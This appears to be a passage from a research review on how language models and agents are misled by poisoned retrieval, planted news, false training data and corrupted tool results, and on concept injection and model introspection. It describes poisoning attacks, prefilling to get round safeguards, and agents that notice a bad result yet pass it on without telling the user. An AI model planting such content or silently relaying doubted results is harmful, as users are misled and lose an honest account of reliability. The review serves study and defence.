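The five models also judged claims about wind energy after reading about unrelated everyday activities. The reading raised their acceptance of false claims by 14 points more than their acceptance of true ones. Acceptance of true claims had less room to rise, since the models already accepted about 89% of them.

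Reminders to think critically helped only partly. In the work decisions, such a reminder reduced the effect of negative accounts by about 37% but did not reduce the effect of positive ones. Some of that reduction is misleading because the reminder made models more cautious even when they had read nothing. It lowered the rate of less cautious choices from 43% to 34%, which left less room for a negative account to lower it further. Zheng and colleagues call this pseudo-robustness. A developer who measured only the gap between reading a negative account and reading nothing would overestimate how much the reminder helped.

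The commercial models answered with reasoning switched off, which is not how people use them for difficult work. Switching it on may not help, however, since positive accounts had a considerably larger effect on Qwen3-32B with reasoning on.

### What a planted document has to do

In retrieval poisoning, someone places a false document where a system that answers from search results will find and use it. The document is not labeled as false, and its author wants it to look ordinary. For the attack to succeed, the search software must first select the document from what may be millions, mainly because it seems to match the question. The document must then change the model's answer, which depends on whether the text is plausible and what the other retrieved documents contain.

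*PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced the attack by adding five false texts for each target question to a collection of millions, and the system gave the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) showed that one text per question could be enough. *InceptionRAG* (2026) reports success rates of 88% and 90% on two sets of questions when two of the ten retrieved documents were false. These results are for Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model.

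The most informative study of current models is *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, November 2026). Zhang and Stadie attacked systems that forecast share prices and the outcomes of sporting, political and economic events, using one invented news article per question. Each article was written as if by someone who knew the question but nothing about the system that would answer it. They tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Claude Sonnet 5.

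To measure the second stage alone, they put the fabricated article directly into the context window. Among forecasts that had pointed the opposite way from the article, 82% of those about shares and 74% of those about events reversed to match it. Some share forecasts are so close to zero that they change direction by chance, but running the model again reversed only 17%. A genuine news article in the same position changed 22% of share decisions, compared with 64% for the fabricated one.

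The first stage, finding the article, depended on how the system searched. Systems that searched once and read five passages found it in 2% to 15% of runs. Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two leading commercial forecasting systems from their published descriptions. These make many differently worded searches, and they found the article in about 90% of runs. On political questions, the two systems reversed 63% and 74% of opposing forecasts, compared with 31% for a system that searched once. Thorough searching normally helps avoid mistakes, but here it mainly made the systems more likely to find the planted article.

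### Doubting everything and doubting nothing

A model that changes its forecast after reading plausible news is gullible only if it could have detected something wrong with the news. The supposed events were dated after its training ended, so it could not check them from memory, and a human analyst might have believed them too.

Zhang and Stadie showed four of the models each passage separately and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fabricated articles, but also 46% of the genuine ones. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, so if 1% of articles are fabricated, a flag raises the probability that a given article is fabricated to about 2%. When told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, however, the models picked the right one 94% of the time. They could rank passages by how suspicious they looked, but could not reliably set a threshold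 for calling one fabricated.

The models rarely used this ability while forecasting, and their written explanations questioned the invented event in only 4% to 6% of cases. One of the rebuilt systems has a supervisor, a model that reads the other agents' forecasts and can run more searches. In 29% of attacked runs, the supervisor's output noted that the event came from a single report or was missing from other coverage. But the system lets the supervisor replace the agents' average only when its confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. The system had no procedure for giving the article less weight, even when the supervisor had flagged the problem.

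Users cannot rely on a model's confidence as a warning either. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) rewrote the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to include plausible errors and tested three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The models gave wrong answers to many questions that they had mostly answered correctly without any passage, and their measured uncertainty stayed low.

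When Zhang and Stadie gave the forecasting systems two fabricated articles that pointed in opposite directions, the systems still tended to make a confident forecast in the direction of whichever article they weighted more. They mentioned the conflict in their written explanations but did not reflect it in their forecasts.

The harm is also easy to miss afterwards. An attacker who guesses the direction of a share price will be right about half the time, and so will the system when its forecasts follow those guesses. Its average accuracy barely changes, so an operator who checks only accuracy will see nothing unusual.

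### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily this could happen outside a laboratory. He had heard that publishing a blog post could be enough to change what chatbots tell people, as he explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He wrote a page on his own little-visited website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing a made-up South Dakota championship.

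Germain wrote the page in 20 minutes. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that within a day, Google's Gemini, the AI summaries above Google's search results and ChatGPT were all repeating its claim that he was a hot-dog-eating champion, while Claude was not fooled. Dev.ua reports that the chatbots sometimes added that the claim might be a joke. Gizmodo found that, after Germain published his story, Google's summary answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating.

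Getting the page retrieved was easy because hardly anyone else had written about the subject. It would be much harder to plant a false answer to a question that thousands of good pages already answer. But many practical questions, such as whether a small company's product is any good, are more like the one about hot dogs because few pages answer them.

The company Podqi studied chatbots' answers to questions about 151 brands and found that between 4% and 15% of the answers included a risky site, such as an imitation of a real shop. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that the chatbot recommended the site in 57% of these answers, listed it without comment in 34%, and warned the shopper away in only 9%.

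### Filtering, voting and labelling

A system can deal with suspect documents in three main ways. It can filter them out before the model answers. It can have the model answer from each document or group of documents separately and combine the answers, as in a vote. Or it can keep all the documents together and tell the model to be careful with them.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared one defence of each kind in October 2026. TrustRAG filters the documents and then resolves conflicts between those that remain. KeywordAgg, adapted from an earlier system called RobustRAG, combines separate answers by their keywords. The third defence was an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence. The model was Llama 3 8B, from 2024, and it received five passages per question. A second model judged how often the answers endorsed the false claim:

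| Questions | False texts planted | Filtering | Voting | Cautious instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 11% | 38% | 66% |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 10% | 71% | 93% |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 9% | 23% | 64% |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 3% | 57% | 91% |

The percentages leave out answers that the judge could not classify, so the columns cover slightly different questions. Each set began with 100.

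Filtering clearly did best here, but both sets contain general-knowledge questions, which a model may still be able to answer from its training after its documents are removed. A forecasting model can't do this because it needs news from after its training. A filter that removed every passage the models in Zhang and Stadie's study labeled fabricated would discard almost half of the real news.

Filters also miss well-disguised falsehoods. In Zhang and Stadie's experiments, a filter that used a model as judge stopped the invented article but passed a genuine one with one figure changed. Some other filters look for unusual patterns in how well the documents match the question, and depend on most of the documents being genuine. Dahal and Xiong report that one of these filters caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when one of the five passages was false, but none when all five were.

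Voting works when false documents are a minority. If a system divides its archive into five parts, makes a forecast from each and reports the median, one false article can affect only one of the five forecasts, but an attacker who gets copies into three parts can control the result. Voting also works poorly for questions that require facts from two documents, because a model that sees only one of them cannot answer. Many HotpotQA questions are of this kind, which may be why voting did worse on them. Voting also requires control over how the archive is divided, which a system that searches the open web does not have.

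Zhang and Stadie tried filtering and voting together. The combination stopped attacks of up to four articles, which had beaten either defence alone, but sixteen altered copies of genuine articles still got through. It also required 48 model calls instead of one, discarded 39% of the genuine news and changed 29% of decisions on days without an attack. Some decisions change whenever a model is run again, so the defence may not have caused all of those changes.

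Keeping the documents preserves whatever is true in them and lets the model tell the user that their accuracy is in doubt. But in Dahal and Xiong's test with one false text, the model endorsed the false claim more often with the cautious instruction than with no defence. The rate rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions, counting all 100 questions in each set. It is unclear why. The instruction did not identify which passage was false, so the model had no new information to act on.

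Labeling a particular document is more useful, as is labeling a particular tool return. The warning in Guo and colleagues' experiment applied to one excerpt and removed about half of that excerpt's effect. In the SMeL test, reasoning models used web addresses to choose well between two conflicting figures, but still let the bad document into their summaries. Somebody also has to know that a source is bad in order to label it, and nobody had told the chatbots about Germain's website.

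These defences are hard to compare fairly because many studies count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the reply, even if the model rejects it. By that measure, TrustRAG made no difference on HotpotQA with one false text, since 60 of 100 replies contained the false answer with or without the defence. By the judge's count, however, replies endorsing the false answer fell from 35 to 11. Dahal and Xiong read 20 replies that the simple count had marked as new failures caused by the defence, and in 14 of them the model mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it.

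A developer who optimised a system for the simple count would thus train it not to tell users about false documents it had found. *GuardRAG* (2026) counts attacks the same way, but it also reports the share of genuine documents that a defence removes by mistake, which directly measures over-distrust.

### Falsehoods learned in training

None of these defences helps if a model has already learned a falsehood in training. In early 2024 the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team posted two papers online about bixonimania, a disease they had invented. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real* that chatbots later warned people about it, although the papers included the words "this entire paper is made up". In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström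 said she had expected language models to pick up the word from blogs, if at all, and was surprised that they picked up the papers.

A falsehood learned in training isn't stored in a passage that software could delete. The obvious repair is to train the model further on the truth. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, October 2026) examined whether this also repairs decisions that depend on the corrected fact.

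Eight models were trained on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and matching copies were trained on the true statements. A direct test compared how probable each model found the true and false capitals as completions of a sentence. The second test was a game with eight city cards. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions from memory, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and a fixed rule chose the card that best fitted its answers. Because the rule was fixed, a wrong card could only come from wrong answers.

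After the false training, the models preferred the false capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but in the game it won only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than in the matching copies. Answers to direct questions can therefore greatly overstate how much a falsehood will affect decisions.

Checking a model's answers for a known false detail can miss part of the damage. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 that claimed police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. When asked for general accounts of the fires, the model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with one of 36 after neutral training. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183, so a check for that number would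 have missed the other eight.

In the correction experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the true capitals after the models had learned false ones in their place. The corrected models were then right in at least 96% of comparisons on the direct test. But in the game they chose the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than picking one of the eight at random. Models that had learned only true capitals before receiving the same correction chose the right card 88.4% of the time.

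After correction, the models' answers to the yes-or-no questions became little better than chance. The models could again complete the sentence about France correctly, but could not use the fact to say whether its capital was among four cities. They were not still acting on the falsehood, as people do in the continued influence effect, since the false capital won on only 25 of 825 boards.

This result comes from three runs of one model, and it depended on how the false statements were introduced in training. When they appeared alongside the true statements instead of replacing them, the corrected models still chose the right card 82.7% of the time.

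## Tool results that agents doubt and still pass on

Forecasting systems usually can't check a planted news article against what they learned in training, because the event supposedly happened afterward. But when an agent looks up a well-known fact or runs a calculation, the model could often have answered correctly without the tool. Researchers can therefore test whether a bad tool result replaces the answer the model would have given, and whether the model notices that the result is bad.

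### Three tools with planted errors

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues published the broadest test of this kind, covering 14 models and three tools. Each tool ran normally, and the researchers then changed only the part of its output that affected the answer.

The first tool was a web search, which the agents used to answer 418 factual questions. Another language model rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer. For a question about the German chancellor, the plausible version named Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. A second version gave "11", the answer to a different question, and a third gave an invented name, Teslan Fengrave.

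The second tool was a sub-agent, a separate model that reads a document and reports back. The agents had to summarise papers and novels from the sub-agent's five-sentence reports, without seeing the texts. In the main corrupted version, one central claim in the report was false. For example, the report on *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, described that design as using convolution instead of attention.

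The third tool ran the agent's Python code on 300 arithmetic problems. Software then scaled every number in the output up or down by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half the problems.

The adoption rate is the share of answers that repeated the planted content, among runs in which the agent received it. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions the model had answered correctly at least twice in three attempts without the tool. The table shows averages across the 14 models for plausible errors.

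| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Agents also accepted cruder errors. They adopted unrelated search answers like "11" in 12.6% of runs, and they adopted 24.5% of the code outputs that were wrong by a factor of between 2 and about 100. All 14 models correctly identified Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey from an earlier rocket flight, after reading the altered results.

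The averages combine very different rates across models. In the code task, Muse Glimmer-30B adopted 5% of the plausible errors and GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60%, although both solved at least 93% of the problems on their own.

Most of these models are small or cheap, so Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These four models adopted 49% to 59% of the plausible errors and overrode 33% to 40% of the answers they had got right without the tool. Each model had only one attempt per question without the tool, so some of those right answers may have been lucky. The samples are too small to rank the four models. Sonnet 5's override rate, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 55%.

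Wrong tool results lowered accuracy more when a task needed two tools. On 54 tasks that combined looking up a fact with a calculation, six models averaged over 98% accuracy when the tools returned correct results. When both results were wrong, accuracy fell to 26% with the sub-agent and 20% with web search.

### When relying on the tool is reasonable

Developers give models tools to supply what the models lack, so accepting a tool's result is not in itself a mistake. Accepting it can be reasonable even when it replaces a correct answer, because the agent does not know that it would have been right without the tool.

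Suppose the code tool is right 99% of the time, the model alone is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the tool is about 17 times as likely as the model to be right. An agent that knew only these figures should use the tool's answer.

Faults in real tools seem to be uncommon. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes an automatic fault detector that flagged 0.80% of 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools. The true fault rate could be lower or higher, since some flags may have been false alarms, and in a separate test the detector caught only 6 of 27 errors hidden in plausible text. Still, an agent used to tools like these would have no reason to expect one that was wrong every time, as the tool in Yang and colleagues' experiment was.

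However, the content of the return can also be evidence of a fault. A positive number raised to a power cannot be negative, and 11 cannot be a chancellor's name. The agents used such evidence to some extent. They adopted 56% of the plausible code errors that kept the right sign but only 15% of those that reversed it, though GPT-5.4-nano adopted 44% of the reversed ones.

How far an agent should rely on a tool also depends on the question. A model's memory of a fact that changes quickly may be out of date, and agents adopted wrong search results more often for such facts (77%) than for facts that never change (60%). But on questions they could answer without the tool, the rates were nearly the same (56% and 54%). The agents had little reason to think the answer to the question about Laika had changed.

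One of the highest override rates in the study, 92%, came from agents answering multiple-choice questions about long texts that they could not read, using only a sub-agent's report. This rate is also one of the easiest to defend. Without the report, the agents got 40% right, and guessing among the four options would have given 25%, so many of their "known" answers were probably guesses. An agent in this position should mostly rely on the report and tell the user that it has not read the text.

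### Signs that the agent noticed

Passing on a result without comment is harder to defend when the agent has noticed a problem with it. Yang and colleagues found several signs that agents do this.

Nearly every model ran code more often after corrupted returns than after correct ones, as if it were trying again. The software applied the same factor to a given problem every time, so an agent that repeated its calculation would get the same wrong number back and might take this as confirmation.

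The written reasoning, which two Qwen models make fully available, is more direct evidence. In the code runs where they adopted the wrong number, these models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and had written down the correct value in 73% and 64%. The figures for the correct value are more reliable, because "conflict" also covered remarks about rounding and formatting. Neither pair shows how often these models detect errors in general, because runs in which they rejected the number are not included.

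Other models expressed doubt much less often. In code runs where the model adopted the tool result, GPT-5.4-mini mentioned a conflict 4% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 14%. In the other runs, the models may have had no doubts, or the doubts may be missing because OpenAI releases only summaries of its models' reasoning.

The agents rarely told the user about any problems they had noticed. Only 4.2% of the answers that adopted the tool result included a warning. Most of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer-30B, which gave one in 53% of the search runs where it adopted the result. Without Muse, the share of answers with a warning falls to 1.5%. This pattern is roughly the reverse of double bookkeeping in psychosis, where patients assert a belief but do not act on it.

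The instructions may partly explain the silence. In the code task, the prompt said "Use the tool to solve the problem", which an agent could take to mean that the tool's output was the required answer. Six of the models adopted 40% of the wrong numbers when the tool returned them, but 2% when the user supplied the same numbers. The two conditions differed in other ways too, so the instruction may not be the cause. For web search, the models adopted a similar share of the false answers whether the user supplied the search results (77%) or they searched themselves (75%).

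### Noticing, checking and correcting

An agent may notice a fault and still not correct it, so some researchers measure the two separately. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models tasks such as booking travel and managing files, and planted at most one fault per run. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of runs when the tool returned an explicit error message, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 27% of runs with no planted fault, though the simulated tools sometimes produced real errors. Taken at face value, these figures mean that agents were about 2.2 times as likely to report a problem when the tool returned a plausible wrong value as when no fault was planted (a likelihood ratio of 2.2).

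Three of the models reason before they answer. They noticed faults 9 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts but changed their next action 10 points more often, and they recovered no more often. Asking agents in the prompt to check each result did not improve detection. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if the files, bookings and other records ended up the same as in a run without a fault, so a run could count as recovered even if the agent gave the user a wrong figure.

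Checking does not always lead to a correction either. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, asked agents questions about small data tables and altered what the tools returned, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store. The tables stayed intact, so an agent could look again, but success on 118 tasks still fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software that ran the agent.

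When only the first tool result was wrong, repeating the whole task and keeping the second answer helped a great deal. A developer who adds an instruction to verify results should therefore compare it with a plain second attempt. Otherwise, an improvement that comes from retrying may be attributed to the instruction. When later tool results could also be wrong, some agents checked, received more bad evidence and still gave the wrong answer.

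An agent can also disclose a problem without acting on it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a model that told the user a required word-counting tool was missing but then carried on with the later steps of the task.

### What a probe can show

Yang and colleagues also used probes to look for recognition inside the models. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's internal states. These probes classified the code tool's first return as correct or corrupted, using only runs in which the model had accepted the number. Given one correct and one corrupted return chosen at random, the probe would rank them correctly at least 99% of the time in all three models tested.

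The probe's success shows that the models' states contain information that separates wrong returns from correct ones. It doesn't mean that the models knew which returns were wrong, because researchers train the probe with labels that the models don't have. The information also may not be about truth. For example, scaling a number can give it extra decimal places or an unusual size, and a probe might pick up on that.

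A model may not be using information that a probe can recover from it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), models had to pick the correct value from several competing ones. In one condition, a probe recovered the correct value in 74% of the trials where the model had answered wrongly, about 37 times the chance rate. To test whether a model uses some information, researchers therefore remove or change that information and see whether the model's behaviour changes, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains.

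*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applied this kind of test to a probe for true and false statements. Removing the internal features most closely aligned with the probe changed the model's behaviour only about a third as often as removing features chosen partly by how active they were. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the opposite problem in image models, where swapping some states changed the model's answer although a probe could read little from them.

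Yang and colleagues' steering experiment comes closer to testing use. Activation steering means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal states as it runs. Yang and colleagues took the average difference between the states after corrupted returns and after correct ones, then added it to push the model towards "corrupted" or subtracted it to push the model towards "correct". The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong number on 100 new problems, using medium-strength pushes.

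| Model | Push towards "correct" | No push | Push towards "corrupted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 83% | 58% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 46% | 39% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29% | 28% | 29% |

In Qwen, this difference seems to affect whether the model accepts a number. The effect is smaller in GPT-OSS, and part of the fall in adoption came from runs that ended without a usable answer. Gemma's adoption rate did not change, although its probe was the most accurate of the three. The steering and the probes used different layers of the network, so Gemma may still use the information.

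Recognizing that an input is unreliable requires information that can affect what the model does next. The Qwen models' written doubts are better evidence of recognition than the near-perfect probes, because a model that writes that a number looks wrong has at least used that judgment to produce text.

### Prompts, labels and further training

Steering is also a possible remedy. A weak push towards "corrupted" reduced Qwen's adoption from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy with wrong returns from 23% to 29%, without reducing its accuracy with correct returns. At four times that strength, adoption fell to 3%, but accuracy with correct returns fell from 100% to 10%. Gemma's accuracy never improved with a push towards "corrupted" but did improve with a push the other way, and nobody knows why.

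Prompts are easier to change. Yang and colleagues tested three added instructions on six models. *Compare* told the agent to compare the return with what it already knew and with the task's constraints. *Verify* told it to make one substantially different check if it found a conflict. *Disclose* told it to give the user the competing claims and the basis for each. The table gives accuracy with correct returns and the adoption rate with plausible errors.

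| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Web search, adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code, adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

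Compare reduced adoption most for search and the sub-agent, but it also caused over-distrust, making agents reject good information. In search, nearly all of the resulting loss of accuracy came from one model, Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with correct results fell from 91% to 72%. Verify caused no such loss on average, and Yang and colleagues recommend it as a starting point, but agents using it still adopted 70% of the false search answers.

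An agent that gives the corrupted value with a clear warning still counts as adopting it, so this table is the wrong measure for Disclose and makes it look weak. The comparison does not show how many more warnings the instruction produced.

Reliability labels had a small effect. The researchers labelled every search result and told the agents to take the label into account. Agents adopted 70.3% of the false answers labelled "low" reliability and 74.9% of those labelled "high", compared with 75.4% without labels. With numerical labels, the rate was 71.5% for a reliability of 0.10 and 73.7% for 0.95. Without the instruction, the labels had no clear effect. Guo and colleagues found that small models also respond too weakly to a stated accuracy. In the labelling experiment, every result in a search carried the same label, so agents could not use the labels to choose a better source. A system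 that labels each source separately might do better.

Further training mostly failed. Yang and colleagues trained three models on search tasks in several ways:

- Imitating successful runs, including 64 in which a model had resisted a false result, made all three models less accurate with correct results and raised adoption in two of them.
- Training on pairs of answers, with resistance preferred to adoption, lowered adoption in all three. The largest drop was 4.7 percentage points, and it cost 1.7 points of accuracy.
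- Rewarding correct answers kept accuracy roughly level but raised adoption slightly in two models.

These experiments used only a few hundred examples each, so more data might help. None of the methods rewarded a model for stating its confidence accurately.

### Worse than having no evidence

An adoption rate does not show whether an agent would have been better off with no tool at all. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blindly Trust It* by varying only whether the agent's tool calls returned faithful evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence. They kept the prompt, available actions and limit of eight steps the same.

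Most of the questions came from HotpotQA. The score, F1, measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer, from 0 to 100. The score for the other two tasks is the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and task | Faithful | None | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, checking factual claims | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
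| Qwen2.5-7B, word problems with a calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, agents did much worse with misleading evidence than with none. In the HotpotQA rows, the misleading evidence was paragraphs on a different subject from the one the agent had searched for. When the researchers used wrong pages that were closer to the topic, Qwen scored 9.5, still well below 22.3. A better search tool raised Qwen's score with faithful evidence to 54.9 but did not help when the evidence was misleading.

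I. J. Good's theorem implies that an ideal reasoner would not expect to do worse by looking at free evidence. These agents did much worse, though not necessarily because they believed what they read. GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its eight steps when the evidence was misleading, so it probably often kept searching until it ran out of steps and never gave the answer it could have given from memory.

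The damage was mostly reversible. When only the first search was misdirected and later ones worked normally, Qwen scored 39.1, not far below the 44.8 it scored when all the evidence was faithful. One bad first result also hurt GPT-4o much less than a series of them did.

Expressing doubt did not keep the agents from failing. Qwen failed more often when its first step contained more hedging words. Harder questions may have caused both the hedging and the failures, but the hedging evidently did not lead the model to reject the evidence.

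### Rejecting evidence requires something to fall back on

Zhang and colleagues tried two simple repairs at several levels of corruption. The first, a warning that the tool might be unreliable, raised HotpotQA scores by 1.4 to 5.7 points. The second was a filter outside the model that drew two tool results independently for each query and accepted the evidence only if they largely agreed. Otherwise, it sent the agent a message that there were no results.

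The filter never let a corrupted return through, yet it raised Qwen's score by at most 5.9 points and lowered that of another model, Llama-3.1-8B, by 1.7 to 4.8 points. One reason is that it also rejected good evidence. When 30% of returns were corrupted, two independent draws would both be sound only 49% of the time, and the filter accepted about half. The filter also worked only because the errors were independent. In the warehouse, two queries to the same corrupted record would agree.

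The other reason is how well the agent could answer without the evidence the filter rejected. Llama scored only 2.9 on these questions without evidence, so a rejection left it with almost nothing to use. Qwen did better without evidence, but only on some questions. With 70% of returns corrupted, the filter raised Qwen's success rate by 50 percentage points on questions it could answer without evidence and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest. Other ways of dividing the questions gave a broadly similar pattern, but the results did not consistently meet the statistical threshold the researchers had set in advance.

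A model can safely reject a false search result about Laika because it has the right answer in memory. The warehouse agent has no memory of its stock, so even a perfect fault detector would be much less useful to it.

The models in this study date from 2024. Current models know more and would have a better fallback on questions like these, but their greater knowledge would not help with private or recent information, which a model has to get from a tool.

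### Tools that behave well until it matters

Like the dishonest supplier, a malicious tool can build a good record before it does harm. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents TRUST-BENCH, a benchmark of 1,970 cases, each with three trial calls to a tool and a proposed final call. In the malicious cases, the tool causes harm only if the final call meets a hidden condition. One search tool, for example, becomes harmful when the agent exports the latest results with cross-checking turned off. Each malicious case has a safe counterpart with the same tool and goal but the missing safeguard restored.

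A defence must either execute or reject the final call. Its score starts at 100 and loses 2 points for each percentage point of malicious calls accepted and 1.5 points for each percentage point of safe calls rejected, with a minimum of zero, so a defence that accepts or rejects every call scores zero.

GPT-5.4, acting as a judge with no special training, also scored zero. It rejected 78% of the malicious calls and 80% of the safe ones, so a rejection has a likelihood ratio of about 0.97 and is almost no help in telling whether a call is malicious. Three existing safeguards scored zero because they accepted every call.

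Yan and colleagues trained their own scorer, VISTA-Guard, which receives the settings of the final call and a summary of the trial calls, including counts of warnings and mismatches. The best version accepted 4.2% of malicious calls and rejected 5.0% of safe ones, for a score of 84.2. On unfamiliar tools from two other benchmarks it scored 56.9, mainly because it rejected 25.5% of safe calls. If one call in a hundred were malicious, about 16% of the calls it rejected would be malicious at the first error rates, and about 4% at the error rates for unfamiliar tools.

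In one case involving a document editor, two of the three trial calls showed that a file's checksum, a code for detecting changes, no longer matched. A language model judging the full record had this evidence in its context window but gave it too little weight and let the harmful call through. VISTA-Guard rejected the call.

VISTA-Guard had the advantage of training on cases built the same way as the main test cases, and real attackers would adapt to it. The benchmark also allows only two responses, so it does not test whether an agent would ask the user first or make the call with the safeguard turned back on.

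## When the corruption is inside the model

A suspicious tool result is text, so an agent can reread it or compare it with other passages, but it can't reread a fault in the model's own internal states. Researchers create such faults on purpose to test whether models can detect them.

### Concept injection

The main method is concept injection, a form of activation steering. To inject the concept "bread", a researcher takes these steps:

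1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its internal state just before it answers. The recording comes from one layer, one of the successive stages that update each token's state.
2. Do the same with many other words and subtract their average. The result, v, is a list of numbers that represents bread in particular.
3. Start an unrelated conversation and add v to the model's states at the same layer, multiplied by a strength α, so that new state = old state + αv.
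4. Ask the model whether it notices anything unusual.

The words in the context window are the same with or without the injection, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from the altered states.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether nine Claude models at Anthropic could detect and name concepts injected into them. Lindsey told the models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and would do so in some trials. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept word. The last condition excluded cases where the model could have worked out the concept from its own output. In one such case, the model first denied noticing anything, then mentioned its "typical amphitheaters", and then reported an injection.

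Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, Opus 4.1 never reported one. The injections did not make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

Opus 4.1's report of an injection is therefore strong evidence that one occurred, but its denial is very weak evidence that none did. If half the trials contain an injection and the model reports a fifth of them, a "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

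The injected concept influenced some of the model's denials. With "ocean" injected, the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Very strong injections overwhelmed the model. With "dust" injected, it described a faint speck of dust as if it were there.

Both models date from 2025, and Anthropic has since released much stronger ones, so the 20% may not apply to current models.

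### Injected thoughts, text and forced replies

Lindsey also tested whether models confuse an injected concept with the text they are reading. He injected an unrelated word while the model read a sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence. At intermediate injection strengths, Opus 4.1 could do both, and all the models did better than chance. This resembles reality monitoring in people, but Lindsey suggests a simple explanation: different attention heads retrieve the two kinds of information.

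Another experiment used prefilling, in which a developer writes part of the model's reply for it. Lindsey forced the model to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually said the word was an accident. When he also injected "bread" into the model's internal states for the text before the forced reply, the model more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. This worked only if the injected word matched the forced one and the injection came before the reply. Models apparently check what they said against earlier states that record what they were about to say.

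Such a check is useful because attackers use prefilling to get around a model's safeguards. But it relies on the earlier states being uncorrupted. The model correctly disowned "bread" until someone altered those states.

### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey sets four criteria that a model's description of its own state must meet to demonstrate what he calls introspective awareness:

- **Accuracy:** the description is true.
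- **Grounding:** the description depends on the state, so a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a language model only because its training taught it to do so fails this test.
- **Internality:** the influence does not pass through the model's own written output.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers a fact about its state, such as that it has a thought about love, before describing it. Merely being pushed to say "love" is not enough.

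The injection experiments provide direct evidence on the first three criteria, but the evidence on metacognitive representation is indirect. Answering whether a thought is unusual seems to require a step beyond simply saying the concept, but Lindsey did not find the representation itself.

Even when a model correctly identifies an injected pattern, most of its answer may be embellishment prompted by the question. Opus 4.1 described one pattern as "overly intense" and said that it stood out unnaturally, but the experiment confirmed only that a pattern was present and what it represented.

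### Detecting a change without identifying it

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a much simpler process could produce the same reports. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a state grew unusually large would detect many injections without monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

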